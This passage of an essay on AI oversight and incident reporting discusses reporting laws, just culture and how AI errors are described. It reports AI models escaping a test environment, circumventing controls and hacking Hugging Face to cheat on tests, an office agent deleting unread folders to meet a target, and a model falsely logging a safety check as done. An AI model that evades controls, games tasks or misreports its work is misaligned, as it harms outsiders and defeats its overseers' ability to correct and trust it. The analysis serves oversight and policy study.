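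Supporters of oversight can reply that it fails when organizations implement it badly. Faas and colleagues draw on Sterz and others (2024), who argue that overseers can be morally responsible only if they understand what is going wrong and can affect the result. In practice, they need enough time, enough information and the authority to stop the system. The studies of people checking code and exam grades fit this view, since feedback seemed to help and lack of time seemed to hurt.

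This reply shows that good oversight is possible, but it does not address Green's complaint about laws that require a human without ensuring those conditions. An organization can easily satisfy such a law by appointing someone who has too little time to check anything. Requiring evidence beforehand, as Green demands, would expose this problem, and it is compatible with the view that well-designed oversight works.

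An overseer with the time, information and authority to override the AI may still not do so if she expects to take the blame for a mistaken override. Kentucky's judges had full authority to reject the recommendation, and could do so by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", but the recommendation still changed their decisions. A firm that wants its employee to stop doubtful deletions should therefore also tell her beforehand that she will not be in trouble if she stops one and the folder turns out to be junk.

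## Which AI errors get reported, and how they are described

If the employee approves the deletion and the client records disappear, the maker of the office agent has to hear about the fault before it can fix it for other customers. For an error to be reported, somebody has to notice it, count it as an incident, decide that reporting it is worth the risk, and describe what happened. Perceived capability, perceived intent and outcome can each affect this process, but researchers have tested only some of these effects.

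| Step | What could affect it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | People check a system less if they think it is capable | Partly tested: people skeptical of AI caught more of its errors |
| Counting it as an incident | No visible harm, or a belief that the AI only malfunctioned | Tested for unfair decisions, inferred for other errors |
| Deciding to report it | Fear of blame | Studied in aviation and medicine, inferred for AI |
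| Describing it | Words that imply intent or malfunction | Tested in vignettes, inferred for real reports |

### Noticing an error and calling it an incident

Most people do not seem to think first of errors when they think about AI. When Banks asked 28 non-experts what language models are and how they work, only six mentioned anything negative. Fourteen did when asked what they thought of the models in general, and participants criticized specific exchanges even more readily. The questions always became more concrete as the interview went on, so some people may have been more critical later only because they had warmed up. Still, asking on a reporting form whether the AI invented a fact or ignored an instruction might bring in more reports than asking about "incidents".

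Perceived intent could also affect which errors get reported. Banks cites research in which people often did not see troubling AI behavior as a moral violation, but were more likely to when they knew something about the underlying algorithm. It is plausible that a user who thinks a chatbot lied is more likely to complain than one who thinks it glitched, but the interviews did not test this.

Outcomes probably matter more. A near miss is an error that could have done harm but didn't. If a backup of the client records turns up the next morning, the agent has still made the same mistake, and its maker could learn as much about why it chose that folder. Near misses can also be far more common than losses. Suppose the agent makes this mistake 100 times a month across all its customers, and a backup exists in 99 of those cases. The maker will receive about one report a month if customers report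 only losses, but 100 if they also report near misses, which may be enough to show what the deleted folders have in common.

Outcome bias discourages reports of near misses, because people who judge a decision by its result may see a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, even though the stated risk was the same.

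### What the law counts as an incident

Legal duties to report AI incidents also depend mainly on outcomes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
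| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident happened | 15 days after the provider learns of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Harm that triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorized access to it; harm from a catastrophe | Same as SB 53 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure |
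| Other triggers | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer | Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later |

The California deadline comes from the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the New York deadline comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, which makes it harder to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion.

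The bill text from the New York State Senate sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The firm's lost client records would fall far short of that, as would most of the errors that researchers have studied. The European threshold is lower, since one serious injury is enough, but a near miss usually doesn't meet it either.

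The trigger for deception is an exception because it does not require anyone to suffer harm. In New York, a developer must file a report if a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53 has a similar trigger, according to a State Assembly analysis.

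The RAISE Act's coverage of deceptive techniques can bring in some of the most informative near misses, but it requires a judgment much like one about intent. If a model records a safety check as complete when it never ran the check, it may have made an error or it may have misled its developer. The Act's list of definitions does not explain what makes a technique deceptive, and the developer is the first to decide. A company that regards "deception" as a figure of speech when applied to software could conclude that it has nothing to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident avoids this problem by referring to an "incident or malfunctioning" and its consequences, but it misses deception that has not yet done harm.

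### Who complains about an algorithm

Victims can report errors too, by complaining, appealing or suing. Some legal scholars have worried that victims will give up when an algorithm made the decision, because they cannot tell how it worked or who is responsible. The research organization RAND tested this in a survey experiment with 5,000 Americans (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*).

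Each participant read two stories. In one, a well-qualified applicant is turned down for a job after submitting a résumé and a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flags an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and denies it. Either an AI algorithm or human staff made each decision. Participants then imagined that this had happened to them and rated how likely they were to take various steps. The table shows the share who were somewhat or very likely to take each step, counting only participants who thought the decision process was unfair.

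| Story and decision maker | Take no action | Complain or appeal | File a lawsuit | Join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job: AI | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Job: human | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefits: AI | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefits: human | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

People were therefore no less willing to challenge an algorithm, and in some cases slightly more willing. The differences were significant for class actions in both stories, and for complaining and for taking no action in the benefits story.

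The table understates the overall difference because many more people thought the AI's decisions were unfair. In the benefits story, 70% of those who read about the AI thought so, compared with 42% of those who read about human staff. Multiplying these shares by the complaint rates shows that 61% thought the AI's decision was unfair and would complain, compared with 33% for the human decision. In the job story, the combined figures are 32% and 11%. Most of the gap arises at the second step, when people decide that something has gone wrong, and little at the third.

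People can want an error corrected without attributing it to prejudice, so these results are compatible with the finding that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates. Participants in the RAND study objected mainly to inaccuracy. Among those who thought the job decision unfair, 90.5% of the AI group agreed that the process might not find the best candidates, compared with 80.3% of the human group. The AI group was less likely than the human group to suspect bias (63.4% versus 73%).

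Treyger and colleagues randomly assigned the decision makers but compared complaint rates only among people who felt the decision was unfair, which weakens the comparison. The smaller group who objected to human staff may have been quicker to take offense in general, and this would hide some of the AI's effect. Saying one would appeal is also much easier than filling in the forms.

### When a report is evidence against the reporter

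A victim who complains has little blame to fear, but the employee who approved the deletion could be blamed because her report would show that she approved it.

Just culture, an approach that developed in aviation and spread to hospitals, tries to make such reports safer without excusing everything. It separates three kinds of conduct:

- **Honest error.** The employee misreads a folder name. Her manager consoles her and looks for ways to make the mistake less likely.
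- **Risky behavior.** She has stopped reading the deletion lists because they have always been fine. Her manager coaches her and asks what made the shortcut attractive.
- **Recklessness.** She knows that the list includes client records and approves it anyway so that she can go home. Her manager disciplines her.

The response depends on what she knew and did, so it stays the same even if a backup turns up. This makes just culture partly a defense against outcome bias. Many cases involving AI agents would probably fall into the middle category, because users get used to approving an agent's requests. A firm cannot console or discipline the agent, but it can use the categories to judge the employee, the manager who gave the agent access and the developers who built it.

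Confidential reporting goes further by keeping the report away from whoever might punish the reporter. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not fine the pilot or suspend their license. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so it is most useful for near misses.

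Danish air traffic controllers once risked punishment and press coverage if they reported their own errors. A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected the people who made them. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the new reports concerned less serious events, so a fairer comparison is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Because the law changed several things at once, reduced fear of punishment can't explain the whole increase.

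Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates of medication errors where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes openly. Fear probably hid errors in the other units, though with only eight units, other differences could explain the result. Staff also face obstacles other than fear. When Evans, Berry and colleagues surveyed 773 Australian doctors and nurses for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), the most common complaint was that nobody told them what happened as a result of their reports.

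Little research directly examines whether employees report an AI's mistakes more or less readily than their own or a colleague's, so applying this to AI errors is an inference. The office employee might find it easier to report a deletion that she can blame on the agent, or harder if the log shows that she approved it.

The California and New York laws keep incident reports confidential, as aviation reporting does, but they lack its protection from penalties. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymized, combined information. California's first summary is due January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But New York's reporting office has to consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.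 Developers can be penalized for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, which an honest report could reveal.

Immunity for reporting errors could let a large company avoid penalties for dangerous practices by confessing to them, whereas a pilot who reports a near miss is one person admitting a mistake. Failing to report is a violation in New York, so companies have a reason to report even when doing so is embarrassing. The RAISE Act also lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, which could shift blame onto users.

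Employees may know about incidents their company would rather keep quiet. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), so an engineer who finds an incident while doing other work might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they seldom see what happens inside AI labs.

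### One intrusion, several descriptions

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the first public report on July 16, disclosing that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

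OpenAI's early statements described the incident without naming anyone who acted. "We had a significant security incident," wrote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In another statement, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved, drawing attention to how capable the models were.

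The technical report that OpenAI published in August described the models as playing a larger role. According to the report, they "circumvented controls", but their actions were "unintended" and "a byproduct" of attempts to solve the tests. "Unintended" here means that OpenAI did not intend the actions. It leaves open whether the models chose the intrusion as a means to an end, although "attempting to solve" implies that they had a goal.

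Most news reports used words that imply intent. Fatimah's headline describes the model as going "rogue". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, calls the models "the culprit". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that they "escaped testing". These words make the models look like the wrongdoers, but "admits" and "its own models" still link OpenAI to the hack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, attributes intent to the model but not to the company, calling the company's attack "accidental" but writing that the model broke in to "cheat on the test by stealing the answers."

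By late August, Engadget, which had also published Moon's article, had shifted its emphasis from the models to the company's failures, as in the headline *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). OpenAI had just published its technical report, so the new wording may reflect new facts more than a change of attitude.

Nobody measured whom readers of these articles blamed, but in vignette experiments, small differences in how researchers described a machine changed how people judged it. Leaving out a fact may matter more than the choice of verb, though. In Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that chose to hack a bank, participants blamed a developer who had skipped security tests even more than they blamed the AI. OpenAI made a comparable choice in the real case when it disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really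 do. Leaving this out of an article probably protects the company from blame more than saying the models "went rogue" does.

California told reporters that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That position is at least arguable because, with no reported deaths or injuries and no catastrophic damage, only the statute's deception trigger could have applied. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, but a model can do that without misleading anyone. A lawyer could also dispute whether a test of hacking ability is "designed to elicit" an escape from the test itself. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but afterward asked California to strengthen it, Constantin reports.

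### The case for and against "cheated"

The best argument for intent words is that they help people predict what a system will do, which is also the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance. An engineer who hears that the office agent "malfunctioned" will look for a broken part and expect the same fault in the same conditions. If she hears that it "cheated" by deleting unread folders to meet a free-space target, she will expect it to find another shortcut once she blocks this one, and she will check its other tasks with targets.

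OpenAI's own account changed in this direction. According to the September update in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A security issue calls for better barriers, while misaligned behavior also calls for changes in training and a search for other cases in which the models affected outsiders.

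The argument against such words is that they imply more than the prediction needs. Freire and colleagues note that even a verb like "says" can encourage readers to see an intentional speaker, and that experts who use such language may assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. A reader who learns that a model cheated may also imagine guilt or malice, and may see the model's developer as another victim.

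In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach objects to "rogue" for a related reason. The recovered record contains about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, but he argues that this number does not make an AI rogue. He separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted and from what Hugging Face confirmed. "Rogue" also fits OpenAI's account poorly, because the word suggests rebellion against orders, and the models were trying to solve the tests they had been given.

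Critics and defenders of language that implies intent each have a point, but about different words. Saying a model "cheated" or "deceived" implies predictions that an engineer can check, such as whether it takes the shortcut more often when doing so raises its score or when no monitor is watching. Regulators could use the same test to decide whether a technique was deceptive, without settling whether the model has a mind. Calling the model "rogue" or a "culprit" adds blame but implies very little about what it will do. Malfunction language is not neutral either, because "security incident" leaves out both the models' strategy and the company's decision to disable safeguards.

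A useful report would therefore describe the system's behavior and the human decisions around it in the same sentence. The office employee could write that the agent, to meet its space target, deleted the folder "old" without opening it, and that her only choices were "Approve" and "Cancel". The maker would then know to fix both the agent's behavior and the choices offered to the user.
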